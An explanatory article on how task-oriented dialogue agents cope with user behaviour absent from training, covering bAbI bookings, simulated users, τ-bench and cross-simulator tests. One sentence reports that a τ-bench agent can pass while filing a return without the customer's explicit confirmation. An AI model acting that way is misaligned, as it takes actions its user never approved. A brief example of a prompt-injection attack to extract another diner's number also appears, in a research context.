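# Task-oriented dialogue systems and unseen user behaviour after deployment

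## What is a task-oriented dialogue system, and what does it mean for its users to change?

A task-oriented dialogue system is a program that completes a defined task for a user through conversation, such as booking a table, changing the date of a flight, or arranging a return. Unlike open-ended chat, the task has an outcome that somebody can check afterwards. These systems are usually used in customer service. Many now run on a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to continue any text it receives. When the model can also use tools, such as an order database, the system is usually called an "agent".

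Developers train these systems on scripted, recorded or simulated conversations. Users after launch mostly want the same things as the users in those conversations, but some go about getting them in ways the conversations didn't include. A system that did well in training can then fail a customer who is behaving reasonably.

### One restaurant booking

*Learning End-to-End Goal-Oriented Dialog* (Bordes, Boureau and Weston, 2016) introduced the bAbI dialogue tasks, a set of scripted restaurant bookings. In one booking, the user says hi, the system offers help, and the user asks for a table in Paris. To search its database, the system needs a location, a cuisine, a price range and a party size. Each of these is a slot, a named blank that the conversation has to fill. Paris fills the location slot. The system asks for the other three in a fixed order, and the user answers that they want Indian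 food for six at a moderate price. The system then issues an API call, a structured command to another program. Here, the call sends the four values to the restaurant database.

The user now asks for French food instead. The system asks whether anything else needs updating, the user says no, and the system repeats the call with the new cuisine. The database returns three restaurants with seven facts about each, including a rating. The system proposes the highest-rated one and makes the reservation when the user accepts. The user then asks for the address.

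The dialogue history is everything up to a given moment, including the API calls and their results. The policy is the rule that chooses the next action or reply from that history. Once the user has said "moderate", all four slots are full and the right action is to search. After the user switches to French food, the slots are still full, but the right action is to ask what else has changed. *End-to-End Task-Completion Neural Dialogue Systems* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes a cinema-ticket system in which one module turns each sentence into an intention and slot values, a tracker keeps the running record, and the policy reads that record. The systems that Bordes and colleagues trained have no explicit slots and use the history directly to pick a reply from a list of 4,212 candidates.

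The script behind the bookings is narrow. It has 43 sentence patterns for the user and 20 for the system, and the user has at most four ways of saying any one thing. The simulated customer revises the request between one and four times, accepts each proposed restaurant with a probability of one in four (and always accepts the last), then asks for the phone number, the address or both. Four of the five tasks each isolate one stage of the booking (issuing the call, updating it, listing options, giving details), and the fifth combines them into full conversations. Each task has 1,000 training conversations. Bordes and colleagues also held back half of the cuisines and cities from training for a separate test, in which the customer follows the same script with the new names.

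### Two ways of training

*Learning End-to-End Goal-Oriented Dialog with Maximal User Task Success* (Rajendran, Ganhotra and Polymenakos, 2019) distinguishes two main training methods, one of which is imitation. The developer collects conversations, cuts each one at every system turn, and trains the model to produce the reply that followed. The Paris booking yields thirteen training items, one for each system reply, counting the two API calls as replies.

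The other method is reinforcement learning, in which the system tries out replies and receives a numerical reward according to how the conversation went. This requires a partner for many conversations. *Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System* (Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues, 2007) estimates that training needs around ten thousand dialogues, while a typical recorded collection has around a thousand. (A POMDP is a model of decisions under uncertainty about the true situation, such as what the user just said.) The researchers therefore trained their system against a simulated user, a program that plays the user's part. The system earned 20 points for a completed task and lost one for every turn, which favours policies that finish quickly.

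In Li and colleagues' version, a neural network estimates how much reward will eventually follow each available action. The system usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally takes a random one so that it can discover alternatives. After every hundred simulated conversations, the network adjusts its estimates based on what happened. Before this training, the system learned to copy a hand-written set of rules.

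### How a program plays the customer

Schatzmann and colleagues' simulator has two parts, a goal and an agenda. The goal consists of constraints (in their example, a bar that serves beer in the centre of town) and requests (its name, address and phone number). The agenda is a stack, a list whose items can be removed only from the top. It starts with a statement for each constraint and a question for each request, with a goodbye at the bottom. On each turn, the simulated user takes the top *n* items off the stack and says them. The number *n* is random and usually small, and represents how much initiative the user takes.

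After the system replies, the simulator adds new acts to the top of the stack. In the worked example, the user asks for a bar serving beer, and the system replies with a wine bar and asks about price. The simulator puts "cheap" on the stack, then a correction about the beer above it. The next turn uses only the correction. The answer about price stays on the stack until the system has confirmed the beer, which gives the simulator a crude sort of memory.

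Probabilities determine how many acts the simulated user says at once, which act a given system reply triggers, and whether a constraint changes. A designer can set them by hand or estimate them from data. *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) notes that the literature often classes the method as rule-based, although it is a probabilistic framework. Some versions do use rules, including the film-booking simulator in *A User Simulator for Task-Completion Dialogues* (2016), so the confusion is understandable. Either way, the simulated user can only do what the design allows. If a spontaneous change of mind has probability zero, the policy will not encounter one in training, however many conversations it goes through.

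More recent work uses a role-played simulator, a general language model that plays the user by following written instructions. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) prints its instructions in full. They direct the model to act as a customer contacting a service representative, follow a scenario strictly, and treat whatever the scenario leaves out as unknown. The model should paraphrase the scenario, release information only as the agent asks for it, and output a stop marker once the customer's goal is met. Some scenarios add a persona, such as a retired librarian of 64 who gets flustered easily and fears that restarting the phone will delete her photographs. A trained simulator is a language model with additional training on what real users wrote. With either kind, there is no table that shows which behaviours the simulated customer will never produce, and how closely it resembles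 a person has to be tested empirically. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) investigated this resemblance with 451 human participants.

The best-known test of this design is τ-bench ("tau-bench"), which Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, built at the company Sierra. It has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. In each, the simulated customer receives an instruction that the agent cannot see. One such customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions; if only one of the two is possible she wants whichever saves more money, and she is sad, in debt and very brief. The agent has tools for reading and changing the order database, a tool for transferring the customer to a human, and a rulebook about matters such as refunds. (Yao and colleagues call the rulebook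 a "policy", in a different sense from the learned policy of reinforcement learning.)

When the conversation ends, a program passes the agent only if the database matches the single correct final state and the agent's messages contained any required information, in this case two sums of money. The agent can otherwise word its messages freely. Yao and colleagues concede that an agent can pass despite behaving improperly, for example by filing a return without the customer's explicit confirmation.

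The benchmark has changed since. Barres and colleagues added telephone support, where the customer also has tools and must, for example, switch off airplane mode when asked. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, from March 2026, added voice calls and a banking domain with 698 internal documents, and fixed a number of older tasks. Flaws remained, and Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026), in *J-tau*, a Japanese adaptation, judged about a tenth of the airline and retail tasks invalid because either no agent could solve them or the expected answer was a matter of luck. They also objected to the scoring, which left out trials in which the agent persistently returned nothing or a malformed tool call. Leaving these out inflates the scores of weak models and makes a τ-bench score hard to interpret without knowing which version produced it.

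### Measuring success

Suppose the system gets its first twelve replies right in the Paris booking, then gives the address of the wrong restaurant in its thirteenth and last. Per-turn accuracy, the share of individual replies that are correct, is 12 out of 13, or 92%. Per-dialogue accuracy is the share of conversations in which every reply is correct, so this conversation counts as a failure.

Both measures are normally computed from transcripts. At each turn, the evaluator gives the system the scripted history and compares its reply with the scripted one. A wrong third reply therefore does not affect the fourth, because the history for the fourth turn contains the scripted reply instead. The measures are also too strict in one respect, because they count a different reply as an error even if it would have served the customer equally well. Bordes and colleagues had this problem with chats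 from a real concierge service, where the operator's "i'll check" and "i'm on it" are interchangeable. For that data, they counted the system as correct if the recorded reply was among its top ten choices.

Task success rate is the share of live or simulated conversations in which the user achieves their goal. Li and colleagues count a success when the system has booked a film that meets the user's constraints. The Paris booking succeeds by an equivalent standard, because six people have a table at a moderately priced French restaurant, even though they don't have its address. It would fail under τ-bench's scoring if the address were among the required information.

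Agents built on language models may also succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, with the same customer and the same task. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced pass^k, the chance that all of *k* attempts at a task succeed. If *c* of *n* recorded attempts succeeded, the estimate for that task is

$$\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k},$$

which they then average over tasks. An agent that succeeds six times out of eight has a pass^1 of 0.75 and a pass^2 of 15/28, about 0.54.

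### What it means for the users to change

Write *g* for the user's goal, $u_t$ for the user's message at turn *t*, $a_t$ for the system's reply, and $h_t$ for the history before that turn. The probability of a whole conversation is a product:

$$P(g,u_1,a_1,\dots,u_n,a_n)=P(g)\prod_{t=1}^{n}U(u_t\mid g,h_t)\,\pi(a_t\mid h_t,u_t)$$

Here *U* describes how users choose their messages and π is the policy, which has to work without seeing *g*. (The API calls determine the database's answers, so the history can include them.) The policy is trained on one user distribution, $U_{train}$, which comes from a script, a set of logs or a simulator, and then meets another, $U_{real}$, in deployment. Distribution shift is the resulting difference between the conversations in training and in deployment. It can matter even if the policy stays the same. Each history contains the user's earlier messages,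 so different users lead the same policy into different situations.

User behaviour is unseen when $U_{real}$ gives some probability to a message in pursuit of a supported goal and $U_{train}$ gives it little or none. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, point out that a simulator can also err in the opposite way, by showing behaviour that real users rarely exhibit. They measure the two errors separately. If *P* is the real distribution over types of behaviour and *Q* is the simulated one, the sum of $P\log(P/Q)$ is large when the simulator misses behaviour that real users exhibit, and the sum of $Q\log(Q/P)$ is large when it produces behaviour that they don't.

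The system's own mistakes can also lead users to behave in ways it has not seen. A model that imitates human clerks learns from the clerks' conversations, and if no clerk gave out a wrong address, no customer in the logs complains about one. When the deployed system gives out a wrong address and the customer complains, the complaint is new to it. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, call this policy-induced shift. Training against a simulator addresses it, because the system then encounters responses to its own errors, but leaves simulator-induced shift, the difference between how the simulator and a real user would respond at the same point. Wang and colleagues define the size of this shift at each turn as an average over the situations that arise with real users, so a developer who has only a simulator cannot compute it.

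Rajendran and colleagues, who altered the restaurant data to create unseen behaviour, limit the term to behaviour that is valid and acceptable and that ideally would have been in the training data. For example, a customer who types "French, six of us, nothing fancy, Paris" in one message shows unseen behaviour if the customers in the training data always waited for questions. The definition excludes out-of-scope requests, such as asking the restaurant system for a taxi, where the system should say that it can't help. It also excludes attacks, such as feeding the system false instructions to extract another diner's phone number, which the system should refuse. Unseen but valid behaviour is harder to handle because the system should complete the task.

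Even when a request is valid, the customer may not get everything they ask for. In one τ-bench conversation, a passenger asks to change a basic economy ticket, which the airline's rules forbid. The agent should decline and offer to cancel and rebook. Real requests also aren't always clearly in or out of scope. Users of the concierge service went off topic and asked for recommendations as well as reservations.

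The mismatch may exist on the day of launch. Zhang and Yu (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, found that customers write differently to a chatbot than to a human agent in their grammatical fluency, politeness and variety of vocabulary. Training data taken from conversations with human agents therefore differs slightly from what the chatbot will receive, even if the company's customers stay the same.

The change may also develop later, as drift. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) followed users of general-purpose chatbots over time. Bing Copilot users narrowed the range of things they asked for, while the less active users in the WildChat collection widened theirs. These chatbots are not booking systems, and the change is mainly in the formula's *P(g)* term, but a developer evidently can't assume that drift will go in one direction.

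Users may also adapt to the system, in which case *U* depends on π and any change to the policy can change how they behave. *Mind the Style* (2026) studies whether people adjust their language to a chatbot's style in short, task-focused exchanges. Such adaptation would complicate retraining, because customers who have learned to type short commands to a clumsy system may keep doing so after an upgrade makes it unnecessary. Their logs would then be a poor guide to how new users write.

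## How can a test contain user behaviour that the model has never seen?

To test a system on unseen user behaviour, a researcher has to be sure that the training conversations didn't contain it. Logs from after launch are a poor source because nobody has marked which parts are new to the system. Researchers have instead controlled which behaviours appear in the training and test conversations. Some delete a behaviour from the training conversations, then compare models trained with and without it on the same test. Others write new behaviour into the test and compare one model's results on the original and modified versions.

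### Deleting behaviour from the training data

Rajendran and colleagues used deletion to turn the restaurant bookings into the modified-bAbI tasks, which they needed for trying out a handover method. They changed what the simulated customer does in the training and validation conversations. (Developers use validation conversations to choose between versions of a model, so a behaviour left in them could still influence the result.) The 1,000 test conversations stayed as they were, and all four of the deleted behaviours are common in them:

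| What the customer never does in training | Test conversations where it happens |
|---|---|
| States a price range before the system asks | 494 |
| Changes the location after the first search | 539 |
| Turns down the first two restaurants | 561 |
| Asks for the phone number | 752 |

The model was a memory network, which stores each earlier line of the conversation as a list of numbers, weighs those lines by how well they match the customer's latest message, and picks a reply from the candidates. With the original training data, it got 98.5% of replies and 77.1% of whole conversations right. Deleting the four behaviours from the training data lowered those figures to 81.7% and 3.7%.

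That 3.7% is a poor forecast of ordinary use because only 20 of the 1,000 test conversations contain none of the deleted behaviours. Of the rest, 178 contain one, 350 two, 340 three and 112 all four. So few conversations avoid all four because the simulator's settings make each behaviour common. The simulated customer asks for the phone number, the address or both with probabilities of 25%, 25% and 50%, so about three quarters of the conversations include a request for the phone number. The opening request fills two of the four slots on average, so about half of the customers state a price range unprompted.

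A company whose customers mostly behaved as expected would see a much smaller drop. If one conversation in ten contained a deleted behaviour and the network still got 77% of the others right, it would get about 70% right overall. The network also generalised a little. Its score of 3.7% means it got 37 conversations right, so at least 17 of those included something that the training data lacked.

Deleting a user behaviour from the training data also deletes the system's replies to it. If no customer in training asks for a phone number, no reply in training gives one out. If every customer accepts the first or second restaurant, the system never proposes a third. By contrast, when a customer volunteers a price range, the system only has to skip a question. The published scores combine all four behaviours, so they mix failures to follow the customer with failures to do something that the training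 never demonstrated.

Bordes and colleagues built a test on the same principle, but held back the names of cuisines and cities instead of behaviours. On full bookings, their memory network got 96.1% of replies right with familiar names and 65.5% with unfamiliar ones. The share of conversations it got entirely right fell from 49.4% to zero. A hand-written set of rules scored 100% on both versions, so the test can be passed. Rajendran and colleagues' network, which had the same general design and was tested on the same bookings, started at 77.1% of conversations, compared with 49.4% for Bordes and colleagues' network. Per-dialogue accuracy evidently depends a lot on the details of training, so a drop measured from another group's baseline would mean little.

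### Adding behaviour to the test

Shalyminov, Eshghi and Lemon (2017), in *Challenging Neural Dialogue Models with Natural Data*, created bAbI+ from the part of the restaurant data that ends when the system issues its API call. They noticed that the customers in this data speak in perfectly clean sentences, and used templates to insert three features of ordinary speech. They added hesitations ("we will be uhm eight") to about 40% of the customer's turns, self-corrections ("with french oh no spanish food") to 21%, and restarts, where the customer begins a phrase again, to 5%. For comparison, they cite a finding that self-corrections occur in 20% of turns in the British National Corpus and 40% in a collection of conversations about following a map.

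The customer still wants the same table, so the correct API call doesn't change. Shalyminov and colleagues also trained a memory network on bAbI+ itself, to find out whether it could learn these features when it had examples. Hupkes, Bouwmeester and Fernández (2018), in *Analysing the potential of seq-to-seq models...*, later repeated the experiment with a different network, which writes its reply word by word and can look back at any word of the conversation as it does so. The figures are the percentages of API calls that were entirely correct:

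| Training data | Test data | Memory network | Word-by-word network |
|---|---|---|---|
| bAbI | bAbI | 100 | 100 |
| bAbI | bAbI+ | 28 | 50.4 |
| bAbI+ | bAbI+ | 53 | 98.7 |
| bAbI+ | bAbI | 99 | 99.2 |

Both networks do badly when the disfluencies are new to them. Training on disfluent conversations nearly solves the problem for one network and leaves the other at 53%. Shalyminov and colleagues gave the memory network up to 100,000 disfluent conversations and still got only 80.5%, from which they concluded that learning such speech from examples alone may be impractical. The second network needed just 1,000, so the difficulty was with that memory network and not with the task. (A parser built on a hand-written grammar scored 100% on both datasets.)

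Hupkes and colleagues also found that, of the three features, self-corrections caused the errors at the API call. A self-correction mentions two values for one slot, such as "six" and "eight", and which one the network used seemed to be random. When the test contained only hesitations and restarts, the network trained on clean data was almost always correct at the API call. Hesitations and restarts did cause some wrong replies earlier in the conversation. A disfluent greeting is longer than a clean one, and the network tended to skip its own greeting and respond as if the customer had already made a request.

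Every self-correction in bAbI+ comes with a signal such as "sorry" or "oh no", which could make the test too easy. Hupkes and colleagues cite an analysis of recorded telephone conversations in which fewer than a fifth of self-corrections had one. When the researchers removed the signals from the test, a network trained with signals still scored 97%, so their presence in the test doesn't matter much, at least for a network that has learned about self-corrections.

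### Adding whole exchanges

Disfluencies change how a customer words a request, but customers also do things between requests, such as checking whether the agent can help at all or complaining that it has misunderstood. *Effects of Naturalistic Variation in Goal-Oriented Dialog* (Ganhotra, Moore and colleagues, 2020) argues that these behaviours are rare in the standard datasets because crowd workers, who write most of the conversations, follow a template and stick to the goal.

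Researchers built one such test from the Natural Conversation Framework, a catalogue of 100 conversation patterns for chatbot designers. They kept the 32 patterns that are most common in conversations with a practical goal and dropped the rest, which belong to other settings, such as quizzes and jokes. For each of the 32, they used rules based on the existing annotations to find test conversations where the pattern could plausibly have occurred, then inserted the customer's new lines and suitable system replies. They read a random 20% of the altered conversations to check that these still made sense, and settled on nine patterns.

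Seven of the nine were added to the full restaurant bookings. Ganhotra and colleagues tested GLMP and BossNet, two models that were among the best at the time, without retraining them. GLMP's share of correct replies fell from 99.2% to 87.2%, and its share of fully correct conversations fell from 88.5% to 12.7%. BossNet fell from 97.8% to 90.4% on replies and from 67.2% to 37.9% on conversations. Because GLMP did better on the ordinary test but worse on the altered one, a developer relying on the published scores would have picked the worse model for customers like these.

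Eight patterns of user behaviour were added to a set of 304 in-car conversations, in which one crowd worker played a driver and another played an assistant for appointments, weather and navigation. Entity F1 scores the specific items in a model's replies, such as place names and times, by combining the share of the model's items that are correct with the share of the correct items that the model included. With the patterns added, GLMP's entity F1 fell from 55.4 to 21.1, and BossNet's from 36.3 to 21.8.

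Ganhotra and colleagues then tested GLMP with each pattern alone. Their figures for average conversation length make it possible to work out how many lines each pattern added to the conversations it changed:

| Pattern added to the in-car test | Conversations changed (of 304) | Lines added to each | Entity F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 55.4 |
| Capability expansion: asks for details of a service the assistant has mentioned | 151 | 10 | 27.6 |
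| Recipient correction: "I'm not talking to you" | 100 | 8 | 50.2 |
| Open request screening: asks a preliminary question before the request | 64 | 2 | 51.6 |
| Example request: asks for an example | 23 | 2 | 53.5 |
| Misunderstanding report: says the assistant misunderstood | 35 | 4 | 55.0 |
| Other correction: "Oh, you mean a different place" | 24 | 2 | 55.2 |
| Closer after a clarification: "thank you" | 139 | 2 | 55.2 |
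| Closer after an unhelpful answer: "oh well" | 6 | 2 | 55.2 |

Capability expansion causes most of the drop in GLMP's score. It changes half of the conversations and halves the score, roughly as if GLMP got every item wrong in the changed conversations. Ganhotra and colleagues suggest this happens because the pattern makes conversations much longer and because the assistant's description of its services introduces names unrelated to the driver's request.

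Length alone probably doesn't explain the drop. Recipient correction adds eight lines to a third of the conversations and lowers the score by only five points, while open request screening adds two lines to a fifth of them and lowers it almost as much. The irrelevant names are a more likely cause, since GLMP builds its replies partly by copying items from earlier in the conversation. A control test with ten added lines of small talk and no names would have settled the question.

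The designers again chose how often each pattern appears. All 1,000 altered restaurant bookings contain at least one added pattern, and 981 contain more than one. In 811, the customer asks the system to expand on its capabilities, which can't be typical of people booking a table. Like the earlier 3.7%, the 12.7% is therefore not a forecast.

The test is lenient in one respect, because Ganhotra and colleagues score only the replies that were in the original conversations. When the driver asks what else the assistant can do, the test supplies a sensible answer and then checks whether GLMP handles the next original turn. The model only has to continue the original conversation after the new behaviour, without responding to the behaviour itself, and it often fails to do this.

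### The customer who cannot react

All of these tests replay a recorded history, so the customer never reacts to the system's mistakes. Hupkes and colleagues say they therefore could not check whether an early wrong reply leads to a wrong API call later.

Replay affects the two accuracy measures differently. It doesn't inflate the 3.7% of modified-bAbI conversations in which every reply was correct, because a live conversation with the scripted customer would be identical to the recorded one as long as the network made no mistakes. It may well inflate the 81.7% of replies that were correct, because after each mistake the network resumes from the correct recorded conversation. Neither figure measures how many bookings a real customer could still have completed after a mistake. Someone who has already said "cheap" and is then asked about price will usually just say it again.

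Replay can also make a good system look bad. *Is MultiWOZ a Solved Task?* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2022) shows this with MultiWOZ, a collection of about 10,000 conversations about hotels, trains, restaurants and similar services. The usual test on this collection replays only the customer's lines and keeps the tested system's own replies in the history. In the paper's example, a customer wants Indian food. The recorded system asked about price, but the system under test asks about the area, which is just as sensible. The recorded customer's next line, "Expensive would be great," doesn't answer that question. One system completed 85.4% of tasks against recorded customers and 91.0% against a simulated user that responded to its replies. Some of that gain may come from an easier customer, because the simulator learned from the same collection, and Cheng and colleagues observe that such models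 favour its most common phrasings.

Takanobu, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Is Your Goal-Oriented Dialog Model Performing Really Well?*, got the opposite result on the same collection. They compared scores for single replies, given a correct history, with scores for whole conversations against an agenda-based simulated user. One system's score fell from 60.4% to 48.5% and another's from 45.3% to 11.8%. They attribute this to mistakes that carry over from one turn to the next. The comparison is not exact, because the first test defines success by the turn and the second by the whole conversation. The two studies are still compatible, because replay lowers a system's score for reasonable replies that differ from the record but doesn't penalise it for mistakes that would have derailed a live conversation, and the balance between these effects varies from system to system.

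Researchers still use recorded histories. In *CONFETTI*, Alkhouli, Margatina and colleagues (2025) tested language models on 109 conversations written by people. They chose replay because it isolates each decision and avoids errors by a simulated user. They also noticed that one large model did better later in long conversations, and suggest that the model may have used the correct history as a set of worked examples.

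The most direct evidence on replay comes from general-purpose assistants. *TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested them on conversations where the user's requirements change. Across 200 cases, models passed 35.0% with replayed user turns and 36.5% with a simulated user that reacted to them. The study then took cases where one model had passed and another had failed, and swapped their user turns. Failing models passed 45.8% of the time when given the user turns from the successful conversation, and 54.2% of passes became failures when the passing models were given the turns from the failed one. When a model received user turns from its own earlier conversation, only 3.6% of the results changed. A replayed test can therefore give about the right average, but its result for any one conversation depends on which system the user was originally talking to.

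### What counts as unseen for a larger model

The models in the deletion and addition experiments were small, even for their time. Rajendran and colleagues' network represented each line with 20 numbers and learned language only from the restaurant bookings, so a request for a phone number was new to it. A modern language model has already trained on many such requests before a developer trains it on bookings. Deleting them from the bookings no longer makes them unseen, so the scores from these experiments are weak evidence of how such a model would do.

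However, some earlier pretrained models were still sensitive to changes in wording. In *On the Robustness of Goal Oriented Dialogue Systems to Real-World Noise*, Krone, Sengupta and Mansour (2021) tested how well BERT, a language model trained on books and Wikipedia, recognised what a customer wanted from a single message. Replacing words with synonyms reduced its accuracy from 96.9% to 57.6% on a set of flight enquiries, but only from 98.8% to 98.3% on a second set covering other kinds of request. Krone and colleagues suspect that the wording of the flight enquiries varied too little, so the model learned to rely on particular words. For example, it treated "plane" as a sign that the customer was asking about aircraft, even where the word meant "flight".

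Newer tests of voice agents use a live simulated caller who shows the added behaviour and can react to the system's mistakes. *EVA-Bench* (2026) includes callers who interrupt, pause for a long time or correct themselves mid-sentence, as well as accents and background noise. The agent under test gets no special preparation. *SpokenUS* (2026) builds a spoken simulated user by adding interruptions and disfluencies to existing task conversations. It bases their rates on research on human speech, so longer sentences, for instance, are more likely to contain a disfluency. These rates are better than ones a designer picks for convenience, but a caller who interrupts at a realistic rate may still be unrealistic in other ways.

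### A checklist for building such a test

- Delete the behaviour from the validation conversations as well as the training ones, then search both for leftovers.
- Keep the original of every conversation you alter, and report the same model's score on both versions.
- Report how many conversations contain each new behaviour, with separate scores for conversations that contain none, one or several. If the overall score is supposed to predict performance in use, take the frequencies from real logs.
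- Test each behaviour alone, alongside a control that adds the same number of harmless lines.
- Have people write the test variants, and keep these separate from any variants that a program generates for training. Krone and colleagues had people write four of their six kinds of variant, including the synonyms, and had specialists confirm that at least 95% of a sample was realistic.
- Make sure that a person or a set of rules can pass the altered test. Train a second model on the new behaviour to find out whether it is merely unfamiliar or too hard for that type of model.
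- Score the system's reply to the new behaviour itself, and accept any reply that would serve the customer.
- Run some of the conversations live, with a user who reacts to mistakes, and measure the task success rate.

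## What happens when a system trained with one simulated user meets a different one?

Unlike recorded customers, simulated ones can react to the system, so researchers have also created unseen behaviour by training a policy with one simulated user and testing it with another. Both simulated users have the same goals, such as booking a table, train or hotel, but pursue them differently. Success rates usually fall, in one study from 88% to 11%. Most of this evidence dates from 2005 to 2022, before agents built on large language models became common. It shows that the effect exists but is a poor guide to its size in current agents.

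A cross-simulator test examines this systematically. A developer trains one policy with each of several simulators, freezes the policies, and runs every policy against every simulator. The results form a square table with a row for each policy and a column for each simulator. The diagonal contains each policy's score with the simulator it trained with. Each row shows how one policy performs with different simulated users, and each column shows how the different policies perform with the same simulated users.

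### Three models of an air traveller

Testing a dialogue policy on a different simulated user from the one it trained with goes back to *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies* (Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues, 2005). Researchers at the time usually reported a policy's performance with the simulator it had trained with, which amounts to testing on the training data. To find out how misleading this was, the team built three simulators from 697 recorded conversations between people and travel-booking systems. The bigram model picks the user's next act based only on the system's last act. The Levin model restricts this to sensible pairs of question and answer. The Pietquin model adds a simple goal, a memory and a level of satisfaction.

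Each policy trained on 100,000 simulated conversations about a flight with four slots. In the test, it earned 25 points for each slot it filled and another 25 for each slot it confirmed, and lost one point per action. The bigram policy scored 129.9 with the bigram model it was trained on, while the best hand-written system scored 108.2 in the recorded conversations. With the Pietquin model, the bigram policy scored only 62.9 (with a standard error of 14.3), partly because it relied on the bigram model's tendency to answer remarks that the other simulators usually ignored. By contrast, the policies trained with the Levin and Pietquin models did about as well with the bigram model as the bigram policy did.

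Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues concluded that a policy trained with a good simulator still works when tested with a poor one, but a policy trained with a poor simulator can fail when tested with a good one. They had no trial with people to confirm which simulators were good. Instead, they checked whether recorded conversations were more successful when the system had acted more like a learned policy. The correlation between similarity and success was 0.28 for the Pietquin policy, 0.21 for the Levin policy and 0.16 for the bigram policy. These results are in the expected order but provide only weak support.

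Comparing simulators with one another can't expose a flaw they all share. In this study, all three policies opened the conversation by asking for all four slots at once, because none of the simulators reflected how unlikely people are to answer so many questions together.

### The averaging rule

If good simulators produce policies that work with everyone, a developer could rank simulators without recruiting any people. With $S_{ij}$ as the success rate of the policy trained with simulator *i* when it talks to simulator *j*, the ranking uses the average across each row:

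$$\bar S_i=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}S_{ij}$$

Hou, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *A Corpus-free State2Seq User Simulator for Task-oriented Dialogue*, explicitly state the rule that a higher average score indicates a better simulator for training. They and others credit the method to the 2005 study, but that study compared individual scores without averaging them. The rule assumes that the simulators in the table, weighted equally, are a fair substitute for real users.

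Kreyssig, Casanueva and colleagues (2018), in *Neural User Simulation for Corpus-based Policy Optimisation for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, provide a simple example. They trained five policies with an agenda-based simulator and five with a neural network that had learned to write user turns from about 1,600 real conversations with a restaurant system. These are the average success rates, in percent:

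| Policies trained with | Tested with agenda-based user | Tested with neural user | Row average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda-based user | 99.5 | 45.5 | 72.5 |
| Neural user | 94.0 | 96.6 | 95.3 |

Policies trained with the agenda-based simulator succeed almost every time with that simulator but fail more than half the time with the neural one. Policies trained with the neural simulator do well with both, so the neural simulator scores 23 points higher under the averaging rule.

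People then held 250 conversations with each of four policies. The two neural policies succeeded in 91.8% and 93.4% of them, and the two agenda-based policies in 90.0% and 88.5%. The order matches the simulated averages, but the gap is only about three points. The gap may be smaller partly because each of the four policies was the best in its group with one of the simulators. One agenda-based policy had succeeded in 71.5% of its conversations with the neural user, well above its group's average of 45.5%. The people's requests were also all achievable, while the simulated users sometimes had to change their goal because no restaurant matched it.

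Within each pair, people had slightly more success with the policy chosen for its score on the simulator it had *not* trained with, though the differences are small enough to be chance. The best of the four policies had trained for only 1,000 conversations, and the others for 4,000. For policies trained with the neural simulator, the extra training lowered average success with the agenda-based user from 97.3% to 94.0%, and success fell for all five policies. Kreyssig and colleagues interpret this as overfitting to the training simulator.

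Hou and colleagues also found that the row averages agreed with results from human testers, in a much smaller trial of film booking. Their simulator had a row average of 55.1%, compared with 43.8% for an agenda-based one. When two experts tested the resulting policies over 50 conversations, the success rates were 77.8% and 57.1% respectively.

### A user with less patience

Simulators usually differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell which difference matters. Li, Park and colleagues (2021), in *DEUS*, instead altered a single rule-based simulator. They trained a policy with User 1, who only wants the task done in few turns, and it succeeded in 87.9% of conversations. The same policy succeeded in 11.1% of conversations with User 2 and 7.6% with User 3, two new users with the same kinds of task.

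All three users start with a patience budget of one point for each slot in the goal plus one for each domain, such as restaurants or trains, and they leave when it runs out. The new users lose points differently from the first. User 2 loses one point for each system reply, plus another for every slot the reply mentions, so a reply that asks for the date and the party size uses up three points. User 2 also asks or answers only one thing per turn, which makes conversations longer.

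User 3 has the same costs but looks ahead. After each turn, it assumes that the remaining slots will use up the budget at the same rate as the completed ones, and it leaves if the budget wouldn't cover them. It therefore gives up roughly as soon as the completed slots have used more than their share of the budget.

Li, Park and colleagues offer two explanations for the collapse with User 2: the policy wastes the user's patience, and the one-item habit pushes conversations past the maximum length. They didn't test the two changes separately. The budget is also very tight. A restaurant goal with three constraints and one question is worth five points. If User 2 raises the four items one at a time, the system has to reply at least four times, which uses four points before it has asked or told the user anything. Some of these tasks may have been nearly impossible. Without a score for a well-designed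 rule-based system, it is unclear how much of the drop from 87.9% a better policy could have avoided.

The researchers then retrained the policy as a company might after launch, without access to the new user's rules. They collected conversations between the old policy and User 2 and trained a network to estimate each user's budget of points and how many points each reply deducted. The estimates had to leave points for users who completed the task and none for users who gave up. Retraining with the estimated deductions as the reward raised success with User 2 to 40.5%, recovering 29 of the 77 percentage points lost.

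For User 3, retraining reached 31.8% when the estimate allowed for a user who looks ahead and 26.7% when it didn't, so assuming the right kind of user added about five percentage points. No scores are reported for the retrained policies with User 1, so retraining may have made them perform worse with the original users.

### When the averages and the people disagree

Lin, Geishauser and colleagues (2022), in *GenTUS*, compared three simulators on the MultiWOZ tasks. ABUS-T is an agenda-based user that speaks in templates. ABUS-S follows the same rules, but a language model writes its sentences. GenTUS is a trained simulator, built by giving a pretrained language model further training on the MultiWOZ conversations, and it produces both the user's act and the sentence. In the table, each simulator result covers 2,000 conversations, 400 for each of five policies, and the row averages are calculated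 from the published figures:

| Policies trained with | ABUS-T | ABUS-S | GenTUS | Row average | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABUS-T | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| ABUS-S | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.79 |
| GenTUS | 0.68 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.86 |

Policies trained with the simulated user ABUS-T score 0.78 when tested with ABUS-T. They score 0.63 with ABUS-S, which differs only in wording, and 0.50 with GenTUS, which differs in both wording and behaviour.

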